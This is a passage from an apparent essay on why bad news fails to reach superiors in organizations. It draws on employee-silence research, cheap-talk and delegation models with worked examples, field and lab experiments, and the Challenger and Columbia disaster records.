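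Employees' own accounts of their silence are more mixed. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time business students. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it important. The most common topic was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed by problems with how the organization worked. They gave these reasons, often more than one each:

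| Concern about speaking up | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Making no difference | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |

Only nine of the 40 mentioned punishment. One consultant said her worry wasn't promotion but "will I become an outcast in the family?"

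A defender of the career view could reply that a bad label and a damaged relationship are career risks too. Milliken and colleagues partly agree, since in their account a "troublemaker" loses people's trust and then their cooperation, which makes it hard to do the job well and eventually reduces the chance of promotion. But this account doesn't cover people who kept quiet to spare somebody else, such as the man who didn't want his predecessor to look bad just before retiring. It also doesn't cover people who see no point in speaking because they expect to be ignored, and who may feel neither fear nor discomfort.

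The interviewees were fairly young and described past events from memory, and people don't always know why they kept quiet. Still, 26 of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken call this shared withholding "organizational silence" and think it spreads as employees watch and talk to one another. A new technician may hear how a manager treated someone who complained and keep quiet from then on, without finding out whether her own manager would do the same.

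### Rules that employees take for granted

Caution learned this way may no longer feel like fear. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies to examine beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, and found that these beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the organization. Speaking up can seem risky simply "because it seems wrong or out of place", they write in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*.

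They identified five beliefs:

- A boss will take criticism of a practice personally, because she probably designed it or identifies with it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

The second belief could have stopped the technician from mentioning her suspicion that the supplier had changed its material. She had ten parts from one delivery and no proof. The director would have decided by the time she had proof.

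The last belief is about careers, and the others may have started that way. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, says employees absorb these beliefs over time from dealing with people in authority. An employee whose first boss punished every complaint may stay silent under a later boss who welcomes complaints. In that case, he learned to stay silent because he feared for his career, but that fear no longer explains his silence.

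Amy Edmondson has also studied "psychological safety", the shared belief in a team that nobody will humiliate or punish a member for admitting a mistake, asking for help or raising a problem. In a 1996 study of hospital units, she found that units with better leadership had more recorded medication errors, probably because their staff felt able to talk about errors, not because they made more of them. A director should therefore not assume that a team with few fault reports has few faults.

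But psychological safety includes protection from both humiliation and punishment, so a link between safety and openness doesn't show which of the two people fear. Research by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) does help separate fear from a sense of futility. They found that psychological safety was more closely related to how much people held back, while believing they could make a difference was more closely related to how much they spoke up. Reassuring employees that they are safe may therefore reduce silence without producing many suggestions if they still expect nothing to change.

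### Managers who heard no complaints

Superiors can reinforce silence without noticing it. In the health-care organization that Tourish and Robson studied, staff rated how much information they sent on important issues at 2.8 on a five-point scale, and how much they needed to send at 4.0. These ratings cover all kinds of information. The evidence about criticism comes mainly from interviews and focus groups, and from what happened when the researchers presented their results.

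Before the survey, the senior managers had all said they were convinced that staff felt free to speak openly to them. Afterward, they refused to accept that the findings represented the staff's views. One suggested that a reliable survey would need to include at least half the staff. They consulted a statistician, who confirmed that the sample was large enough, and then disregarded his advice. They accepted the favorable findings without discussion. When they learned that many employees called them "control freaks", one manager took it as a compliment to their high standards.

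Another manager objected that no one had ever made such comments to him, which is what one would expect if employees kept their criticism to themselves. The group decided to suppress the report.

A new member of the senior team had also privately called her colleagues control freaks, and she later told the researchers that she disagreed with how the team had reacted. But during the meeting she repeated the majority's view, sometimes as forcefully as anyone. She may have feared for her position or just found it awkward to contradict a room full of colleagues, and her behavior would have looked the same either way.

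In a later paper, *Sensemaking and the distortion of critical upward communication in organisations*, Tourish and Robson argue that managers often don't realize they discourage criticism. People are especially sensitive to negative comments and want others to share their good opinion of themselves. A manager who stiffens at a complaint may think she has listened politely, while the subordinate decides not to complain again. Her discomfort can suppress bad news as effectively as the subordinate's own discomfort.

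The problem persists in hospitals. *They say they listen but do they really listen* (Creese et al., 2024) found that doctors met three barriers when they gave feedback: the organization didn't hear it, managers were out of touch with front-line staff, and managers denied the problems that doctors raised.

### Optimistic reports on software projects

Software projects offer a more direct measure of what reaches management, because project managers regularly report whether the work is on schedule. According to *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*, Snow, Keil and Wallace found in 2007 that more than 60 percent of the status reports they examined were biased, generally toward optimism.

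Repeated retelling doesn't explain this well, since a project manager is usually close to the work and the bias enters when he writes the report. However, an optimistic report doesn't show the reason for the bias. He might be protecting his career, sparing an anxious executive or overestimating how much of the work is done.

The circumstances in which people bias their reports are more informative. *Biased project status reports* surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies and found that bias was more likely on projects that were large, important and poorly controlled. Size and importance fit both views, because they raise the stakes for a career and also make a failure more unpleasant to announce. Weak controls fit the career view better, because they reduce the risk that a misleading report will be discovered but shouldn't make the truth any harder to say.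 However, weak controls might also leave honest managers with a poor idea of how their projects are doing.

### Silence without a career at stake

The earlier model of the team lead's choice shows why it is hard to say how much silence is due to careers. In that model, $A(c - qL)$ is what he gains in career terms by hiding the cracks, and $g$ is how much he dislikes misleading the director. Let $d$ be how unpleasant he finds it to tell her. He now hides the cracks if

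$$A(c - qL) + d > g$$

Suppose the career gain is 2, $d$ is 2 and $g$ is 3. He hides the cracks because the career gain and $d$ add up to 4, which is more than $g$. He would report them if he no longer had a career to protect, or if telling her became painless, because either change would reduce the total to 2. Both motives are necessary for his silence here and neither is sufficient, so it makes no sense to ask what share of it comes from his career. If $d$ were 4, he would keep quiet even in his last month at work.

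The experiments with strangers suggest that $d$ can exceed $g$ when no career is involved. They don't show how often this happens at work, where $g$ may be much larger. An engineer who knows that a cracked part could injure someone has a stronger reason to speak than a passenger who finds a postcard. But in the postcard experiment the bias appeared only for important messages, so discomfort may also grow as the news gets more serious.

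Laboratory experiments can give participants a superior without putting their careers at stake. In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See describe a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which they and a colleague found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. Powerless people may keep quiet because they are uncomfortable or expect to be ignored, and an hour with a boss in an experiment can produce a mild version of either experience.

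A better test would compare reports from people about to retire with reports from similar colleagues who are staying. If present career risks explain most silence, those about to retire should be much franker. If they are just as vague as their colleagues, the cause is more likely to be discomfort or habit. The test couldn't show whether the habit began with fear for their careers 30 years earlier. But a firm could use it to judge whether changing its promotion rules is likely to get franker reports from its current staff.

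## The view that the quality of reports depends on who decides

A team lead who has no promotion to lose and doesn't mind giving bad news may still be vague about the cracks in a supplier's parts. He may want the firm to keep the supplier, because a change would mean months of extra work for his team. If the director learns how bad the parts are, she will probably cut the order by more than he would like. On this view, he is vague because she will decide, and he would speak plainly if he could choose the supplier himself.

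In that case, the subordinate hides the cracks because he and the director want different decisions, not because he fears for his career or hates giving bad news. The director could test this by letting him choose the supplier while still asking him about faults. If he cares only about the decision, he will then have nothing to lose by telling her everything, but fear or discomfort would still lead him to hide the cracks.

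### Why a vague report can be the best available

The standard model of this situation assumes cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an informed sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies.

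Suppose the director must decide what share of next year's order to give the supplier. The right share for the firm, $\theta$, depends on the quality of the parts and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the team lead knows $\theta$. If the director chooses a share $y$, her loss is $(y-\theta)^2$. The team lead wants the share to be $\theta + b$, where the preference gap $b$ is 0.1.

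The director can't rely on an exact figure from him. If she believed his figures and the right share were 0.5, he would report 0.6. She would expect this and subtract 0.1 from his figure, so he would add 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer report leaves him less room to exaggerate. Suppose he tells her only whether the right share is below or above 0.3. She then chooses the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for "below 0.3" and 0.65 for "above 0.3". When the right share is 0.25, he would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below 0.3". He would like to exaggerate a little, but he could do so only by saying "above 0.3", which would increase the order by more than he wants.

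The boundary has to be 0.3 because when the right share is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two possible decisions, so he is indifferent between them. If the boundary were 0.5, she would choose 0.25 or 0.75. When the right share was 0.45, he would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he would falsely claim that the right share was above 0.5.

Within a range of length $l$, her squared error averages $l^2/12$. Her expected loss is therefore $(0.3^3 + 0.7^3)/12$, or about 0.031. With no report at all, she would choose 0.5 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so even this crude report removes more than half of the loss.

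The director's average decision is 0.5, exactly what it should be, even though the team lead says "above 0.3" in 70 percent of cases. His reports may sound optimistic, but she knows how he uses the phrase. The model therefore predicts vague reports, whereas the usual complaint is that reports are too positive.

A smaller preference gap allows more detail. For the team lead to be indifferent at each boundary, each range has to be $4b$ longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range is tiny, $N$ ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if

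$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

This permits two ranges at $b = 0.1$ and three at $b = 0.05$. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, only one range remains, from 0 to 1, and the report is useless because the right share always lies in that range.

Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are more alike, provided that they settle on the most detailed reports possible in equilibrium. (Kono and Kandori's 2021 *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* corrected the proof that such ranges exist, but the theorem itself stands.) This condition matters because there is always another equilibrium, in which the director ignores the team lead, who therefore has no reason to say anything useful. The model gives an upper limit on what the director can learn, and a firm may fall well short of it.

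### Asking or delegating

The director could also let the team lead decide. He would choose $\theta + b$ every time, so she would lose $b^2$, which is 0.01 at a gap of 0.1. That is about a third of what she loses by asking him and deciding herself. The comparison at other gaps looks like this:

| Preference gap $b$ | Ranges he can report | Loss if she asks | Loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
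| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this setting, delegation beats communication whenever communication conveys anything at all, a result that comes from Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. The reason is visible in the formula for the director's loss when the team lead can report $N$ ranges:

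$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

With two or more ranges, the second term alone is at least $b^2$, the director's entire loss from delegating. If she keeps the decision, she avoids the subordinate's bias, but his reports become so vague that she loses more than she would have from the bias.

Once $b^2$ exceeds 1/12, at a gap of about 0.29, the director does better to ignore him and choose 0.5 than to delegate. Because 0.29 is also the standard deviation of the right share, she should delegate as long as the gap between them is smaller than the typical error she would make on her own. Dessein's general result also compares the conflict of interest with the superior's uncertainty. If the director already knew that the right share was between 0.4 and 0.6, her limit would fall to about 0.06, and she should keep many decisions that a less informed director should delegate.

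Prendergast expected the opposite for firms full of yes men, but his workers had no stake in the decision.

### Caps, vetoes and go-betweens

The director can do better than full delegation if she can set limits and keep to them. In Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, which builds on work by Bengt Holmström and others, the best rule lets the subordinate choose anything up to $1-b$. At a gap of 0.1, the team lead may give the supplier any share up to 0.9. The cap binds only when the right share is above 0.8, and if the director knew only that, she would choose 0.9 herself. Her expected loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The gain is small at this gap but grows as the gap widens, and delegating with a cap is still worthwhile at a gap of 0.3, where the expected loss is 0.054.

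Dessein found that keeping a veto as a similar safeguard typically makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One explanation is that she will use the veto when a proposal looks inflated. The team lead then has to shape his proposals to get them accepted, she has to guess what they conceal, and part of the communication problem returns. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this finding with a different model of delegation and vetoes in which it does not hold. The case against vetoes is therefore weaker than the case for delegating when the gap is small.

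Dessein also identified cases in which the superior does best by giving the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the gap is 0.3, so that the director would rather decide blind than let the team lead decide. A manager halfway between them wants 0.15 more than the director, and the team lead wants 0.15 more than the manager. If the manager decides, the team lead can credibly tell her whether the right share is below or above 0.2, and she adds 0.15 to her best estimate. The director's expected loss is then 0.066, compared with 0.083 if she decided blind and 0.09 if she delegated to the team lead.

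In this example, the manager is useful because she is a compromise between the director and the staff, so her layer would help even if the director had time to supervise everyone herself.

Liang studied what happens when a superior cannot reach the informed person directly and has to delegate through an intermediary. If the manager's preferences lie between the director's and the team lead's, the director loses nothing by delegating through the manager. The director caps the manager's choice at 0.9, and the manager lets the team lead choose anything within that range. But suppose the team lead's preferences differ from the director's by 0.1 and the manager's differ by 0.2. The manager then forbids the team lead to choose anything below 0.3, because she thinks he would sometimes order too little. The director's loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0153, which is still only half of what she would lose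 by talking to the team lead directly and deciding herself.

### Reports that pass through several hands

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, extended the model to chains in which people can communicate only through intermediaries, each of whom may try to influence the final decision. They first considered pure-strategy equilibria, in which each person always responds the same way to the same message. In these equilibria, intermediaries can't improve on direct communication, and their order makes no difference. Intermediaries with stronger biases can only reduce the information that gets through.

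In the example with a gap of 0.1, a manager could sit between the team lead and the director. When she hears "below 0.3", she knows only that the right share is 0.15 on average. If she wants 0.2 more than the director does, her ideal share is 0.35 on average, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she passes the report on unchanged. She does so as long as her gap is no more than 0.25, which is two and a half times the team lead's. A manager with a gap of 0.3 would always say "above 0.3", so the director would learn nothing.

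Each intermediary only has to be willing to pass on both reports, and her position in the chain doesn't affect that willingness. Four managers with a gap of 0.2 therefore lose no more information than one does. In Williamson's model, by contrast, every link loses a fraction of what reaches it. In this model, the most biased person in the chain limits how much information gets through, so a firm would gain more by replacing that person than by removing a layer at random. The model assumes that nobody mishears, forgets or has to shorten anything.

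More detailed reports are easier to disrupt. A team lead with a gap of 0.05 could report three ranges directly to the director, who would choose about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A manager with a gap of 0.15 would pass on the lowest report as the middle one. The chain can then convey only two ranges, and the director's loss rises from 0.016 to 0.023.

None of these conclusions holds for mixed equilibria, in which someone chooses at random between messages. An intermediary can then improve communication by changing messages at random. Board and Blume (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found something similar for a channel that sometimes garbles messages by accident. With the squared losses and uniform state used here, a small amount of noise can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias.

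To see why, suppose the team lead's gap is 0.3, so he can't tell the director anything useful in person. He would never admit that the right share was below 0.1, because she would then cut the order to 0.05, which is far too low for him even when the parts are terrible.

In another version, a manager sits between the team lead and the director, and wants a share 0.15 lower than the director does. The team lead tells the manager whether the right share is below or above 0.1. The manager passes on every "below" report, but changes about 7 percent of the "above" reports to "below". The director knows this, so when she hears "below" she chooses 0.25, because the parts may be better than reported. When she hears "above", she chooses 0.55. The team lead will accept 0.25 when the parts are terrible, so he tells the truth. The director's expected loss is 0.071, less than if she decided without a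 report or let the team lead choose freely.

The manager is willing to behave like this because, after an "above" report, she wants a share of 0.40 on average, which is halfway between the two decisions she can bring about, so she is indifferent between them. Her indifference also makes the arrangement fragile, since she has no reason to prefer 7 percent to 20. It's hard to imagine a firm designing it on purpose.

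Still, the result weakens Dessein's case for delegation in tall hierarchies. Liang found that when the superior can't reach the informed person directly, delegation does worse than communication through an intermediary for some combinations of preferences. Intermediaries whose bias is opposite to the subordinate's can help by filtering reports, and they are poor at passing authority down because of that same bias.

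### When somebody has to find out first

In all these models the team lead already knows the answer. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked who would do the work of finding it out. In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a good project. Each can make an effort to learn about the projects, and neither will pick one without knowing more about it, because some are very bad.

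Let $E$ be the chance that the superior becomes informed and $e$ the chance that the subordinate does. Her favorite project earns her $B$, and his favorite earns her only $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If she has formal authority and is informed, she chooses her own favorite. If only he is informed, he proposes his favorite and she accepts it, since $\alpha B$ is better than nothing. He then has real authority without formal authority. Her expected payoff is

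$$EB + (1-E)e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of her effort. His favorite is worth $V$ to him, but his own work matters only when she is uninformed. He therefore increases his effort until its marginal cost equals

$$(1-E)V$$

The more she finds out for herself, the less reason he has to find out anything.

Suppose that $V = 30$ and that effort costs each of them 25 times the square of their chance of becoming informed. He then chooses $e = 0.6(1-E)$. If she makes no effort, he becomes informed 60 percent of the time. If she raises her own chance to 20 percent, his drops to 48 percent, and the chance that at least one of them is informed falls from 60 to 58 percent. With $B = 30$ and $\alpha B = 25$, her expected payoff also falls, from 15 to 14.6.

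The superior would like to promise not to investigate, but once the subordinate has done his work, she gains by checking it, and he knows this. Aghion and Tirole argue that overload solves the problem, because a superior with too many subordinates can't check them all. In their model, the best span of control is always somewhat too wide, in the sense that she would gain from having one fewer subordinate if the others' behavior stayed the same. An overloaded superior keeps her formal authority, but real authority moves to her subordinates. In the example, the subordinate's proposal settles 20 percent of cases when both choose their best effort. If overload cuts her chance of being informed to 10 percent, his proposal settles 49 percent.

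Urgent decisions have the same effect because they leave the superior little time to investigate. Performance pay can too, since a subordinate who shares in the profit works harder and needs less checking.

If a superior gives a subordinate formal authority over a decision, the subordinate works harder because she can no longer overrule him, but she loses control over the choice. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, and to keep those they are already well informed about.

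The model also covers early warnings, such as a tip from the subordinate that would make the superior's own investigation easier. If she has formal authority, sharing the tip makes her more likely to become informed and choose her favorite project, which gives him a fraction $\beta$ of what he would get from his own favorite. If he keeps the tip to himself, he gets his own favorite with probability $e$ whenever she stays uninformed. He shares it only if $\beta > e$. For example, a team lead with a 50 percent chance of finding the best solution himself would keep quiet if the director's choice gave him 30 percent of what he wants, but speak up if it gave him 80 percent.

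A team lead with formal authority over a decision gains from his superior being informed, because she can only help him when he is stuck. When their preferences differ a lot, he is more open with a superior who can't take the decision away from him. But if sharing information takes time, a well-informed team lead with full authority may not bother. He may then share more when his superior has the authority, as long as the two of them want nearly the same thing.

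### Cards and government purchases

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned this model into a laboratory game. A superior and a subordinate saw 36 cards. One lay face up and was worth 10 points to each of them. The others included one favorite card for each player, worth 40 points to that player, and 33 worthless cards. The superior could first hand the choice of card to the subordinate. Both then chose how much effort to put into learning where the cards were, and the player without the choice could recommend a card.

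People used authority much as the model predicts. Superiors who kept the choice and knew the cards always picked their own favorite. Those who kept the choice but didn't know the cards followed the subordinate's recommendation in 94 percent of cases. Subordinates who knew the cards recommended their own favorite 93 percent of the time.

Delegation itself was much rarer than predicted. The versions of the game differed in how much each player earned from the other's favorite card:

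| Superior's points from subordinate's favorite | Subordinate's points from superior's favorite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 14% |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 36% |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 43% |

In the last two versions, superiors who delegated earned 30 and 45 percent more than those who did not. Superiors chose whether to delegate, so other differences between the two groups may account for part of the gap. But Fehr and colleagues also asked superiors how hard they expected their subordinates to work. Given those expectations, superiors who kept the choice would have expected to earn more by delegating and then responding sensibly in 68 percent of cases in the third version and 92 percent in the fourth. Practice helped somewhat, but superiors delegated only 56.5 percent of the time in the last 25 rounds of a version with 50 rounds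 and a larger reward for delegating.

A likely reason is that people dislike being overruled. A superior who had delegated, learned where the cards were and then watched the subordinate pick his own favorite was less likely to delegate in the next round, even though she earned exactly the same as if she had known nothing. In a survey, superiors rated this outcome 4.6 out of 7 when they had known where the cards were and 6.0 when they had not.

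Players without the choice also worked less than the model predicts, and 30 to 50 percent made no effort, even though a little effort cost little and would almost always have been profitable. Players with the choice worked too hard. A superior who keeps decisions to herself may therefore discourage her subordinates even more than Aghion and Tirole supposed. The experiment can't show whether she would also get vaguer reports, because players could only point to a card.

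In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) report a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. They shifted authority over purchases from the officers' monitors to some of the officers, and separately introduced financial incentives. Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9 percent without reducing quality.

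This result counts against the common fear that officials with more freedom will waste or steal public money. It is stronger evidence for delegation than for any particular model of it. Prices could have fallen because officers searched harder once nobody could overrule them, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Or the officers may have known things about suppliers that they could not credibly tell a monitor, as in Dessein's. Monitors may also have slowed purchases down. The models usually assume that the superior wants what the organization wants, but a monitor may have other aims.

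VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, recommends combining more autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior steps in afterwards only if the harm is large. The VoxDev article also raises the possibility that greater autonomy would attract dishonest officers over time, which an experiment with officers already in the job couldn't detect.

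### When lying has a price

Much of the argument about vagueness assumes that lying has no cost. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory on direct communication makes one of two extreme assumptions. Either people can say anything at no cost, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, or they can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify what they say.

The second assumption, that the team lead can hide the test record but not falsify it, leads to a very different conclusion. He shows the record if the parts are excellent, so the director concludes from a missing record that they are less than excellent. To avoid that conclusion, he also shows it when they are good, and the same reasoning continues down to the worst parts. The director ends up fully informed, but only if she knows that the record exists.

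Most reports at work fall between these extremes. A false figure may come to light later, and many people dislike lying even when it won't. Suppose that reporting $r$ when the true value is $\theta$ lowers the team lead's payoff by $k(r-\theta)^2$. Away from the ends of the scale, there is an equilibrium in which he exaggerates by $b/k$ and the director subtracts the same amount, so she learns the true value. With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, he adds 0.2 to the true value. He runs out of room to exaggerate only near the top of the scale, where the best cases become hard to tell apart.

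A small disincentive to lie can thus replace vagueness with routine exaggeration, which is closer to what managers complain about. It also leads the director to discount honest reports from newcomers. If the right share is 0.5 and a new team lead says so, the director takes it to mean 0.3.

A superior can correct for a subordinate's bias only if she knows how far their preferences differ. A director who doesn't know that her team lead is fond of a supplier, for example, has no reason to read "minor defects" in the lead's report as anything worse. In the basic models the superior always knows the size of the gap, so vague or inflated reports leave her uncertain but never mislead her on average. These models therefore rule out Boulding's executives, who operate in imaginary worlds. But the senior managers whom Tourish and Robson studied took praise at face value and rejected criticism, so at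 least some superiors don't correct for what their subordinates want.

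## What the Challenger, Columbia and Nokia records show about the causes

Failures in real hierarchies leave records. After a disaster, investigators ask people what they knew and whom they told, and each explanation of distortion predicts something different about the answers:

- If retelling is the cause, people pass on what they honestly understood, and the wording shifts at each handover.
- If losses multiply with every layer, the message gets somewhat worse at each link and doesn't vanish at a single one.
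- If layers filter well, routine problems stay low and serious ones reach the top.
- If people protect their careers, they soften news for those who control their prospects, and people with less to lose are blunter.
- If discomfort or learned caution is the cause, people keep quiet even when a superior asks for objections.
- If reports depend on who decides, news stops with someone who would lose a decision by passing it on.

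### The objection to launching Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued that the rings might not seal in the cold.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, launch approval passed through four levels. Thiokol, a contractor, was at Level IV. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and his superior Stanley Reinartz were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich managed the shuttle program at Level II, and Jesse Moore headed space flight at Level I.

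Managers understood Thiokol's message differently from the start. In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, while Reinartz heard only questions that somebody should look into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

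At 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers presented their charts to Marshall. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

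Thiokol asked for five minutes alone and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. At about 11 p.m. the company recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

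Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich soon afterward. They warned him that bad weather would delay the ships that recovered the boosters, which might cost NASA the parachutes, but they didn't mention the O-rings. By the time of the launch, the objection had traveled this far:

| Person | Position | What he knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Level III | The whole argument, apart from Thiokol's private discussion |
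| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and everybody now agreed to launch |
| Aldrich | Level II | The recovery ships would be out of position |
| Moore | Level I | Nothing about the objection |

This is not the steady decay in Williamson's formula. The objection reached Level III in full, with charts, and stopped there.

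### Concealment or accepted rules

The Rogers Commission criticized managers at Marshall for tending to contain serious problems and resolve them internally. Lovingood's advice to Reinartz supports this criticism, as does the call to Aldrich, in which Mulloy could have mentioned the O-rings but did not. The commission also found that the boosters had been under a "launch constraint", a formal flag for a safety problem, since July 1985. Mulloy had waived it six times in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew.

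In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) writes that she chose the Challenger case as an example of misconduct. She changed her mind after finding, in the thirteenth month of her research, that the apparent violations complied with NASA's rules. A launch constraint required an extra review rather than a halt, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception after that review.

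She also checked the original memos. The commission had reported that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, called the joint design unacceptable in 1977, but Ray had actually called "no change" unacceptable and listed designs that would work. When Boisjoly warned of a catastrophe in 1985, he was using NASA's official term for a category of failure that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, so his readers did not find the word alarming.

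Vaughan's own explanation is "structural secrecy", in which an organization's structure hides how serious a problem is without anyone intending it. Charts and arguments that filled a day at the lowest review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the highest. The engineers who opposed the launch had helped classify O-ring damage as an acceptable risk on earlier flights. Aldrich's testimony fits this account. He said that after early 1985 the reviews mentioned O-ring erosion only as another instance that was not of concern. Mulloy's project didn't class erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention.

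On the waivers, the commission and Vaughan can both be right. The commission found that no system required managers to bring waivers to every level, so Mulloy could follow the rules and still leave Aldrich uninformed. Mulloy explained the telephone call similarly. The weather at sea exceeded a written launch criterion, so he had to discuss it. Because no criterion existed for joint temperature, he regarded the O-rings as a Level III issue that Thiokol had resolved. The commission's finding that Level III managers believed they had an ample margin of safety also supports Vaughan's account.

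Her account explains the night before the launch less well than the years leading up to it. NASA had come to accept O-ring damage within the range of its experience, and Thiokol's engineers objected because this flight would fall outside that range. A colleague also urged Reinartz to take the matter to more senior managers. He deliberately chose not to, but his testimony does not show that he thought he was hiding a danger.

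### Customers, rank and the right to decide

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer, which is close to the career view. Lund's testimony suggests less calculation. He said he had always had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready, and that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail. The career view does not explain the engineers' behavior well. Boisjoly argued in front of the customer, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing after his company had changed its position.

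The silence after Reinartz's question looks more like learned deference. Boisjoly testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's input and then decide. Vaughan quotes another engineer, who told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but was "not of that grade structure".

Where the news stopped fits the view that what people report depends on who will make the decision. Lucas and the launch director, Gene Thomas, both testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known the facts. By treating the question as a Level III issue, Mulloy and Reinartz kept real authority over it. But keeping that authority could have been their motive only if they expected their superiors to overrule them. If they sincerely thought the problem was solved, they did what people in Garicano's model do, and the filter failed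 because they were wrong about the problem.

Retelling better explains how a second warning was weakened. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, worried that ice on the launch pad might strike the vehicle. Rocco Petrone, a Rockwell division president, telephoned from California and told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. At a meeting that began about 15 minutes later, one of them told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered hearing that the ice posed a small additional risk and that Rockwell had not asked him to stop. Each version was a little milder than the one before. Politeness toward a customer could also have softened the message, and Petrone described his instruction only after the accident. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and did not consider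 the ice a cause of the accident.

### Two estimates a thousandfold apart

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, described a much older gap between levels. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

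Such a gap could arise if each layer of the hierarchy played down the risk, but the estimates for the main engines don't follow that pattern. Engineers at Marshall put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 300, an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, at 1 in 10,000. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000. The engineers' estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 100, and the lowest came from the contractor, at the bottom of the hierarchy.

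The managers' figure may not have come from a report by their subordinates. In a document that Feynman quotes, NASA officials argued that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0" and said they relied on engineering judgment for such flights instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman offered two explanations for the figure. Managers may have exaggerated it to assure the government of success and keep its money coming, in which case the distortion occurred above them, between NASA and its funders. Or they may have sincerely believed it, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

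Managers could learn very little about the true risk of losing a shuttle from the first 24 flights, which all returned safely. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79 percent chance of completing all 24 without a loss. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster.

### Columbia's missing doubts

Columbia, the second case, broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage and that managers refused. The request did reach the managers, so distortion of upward communication can't fully explain what happened.

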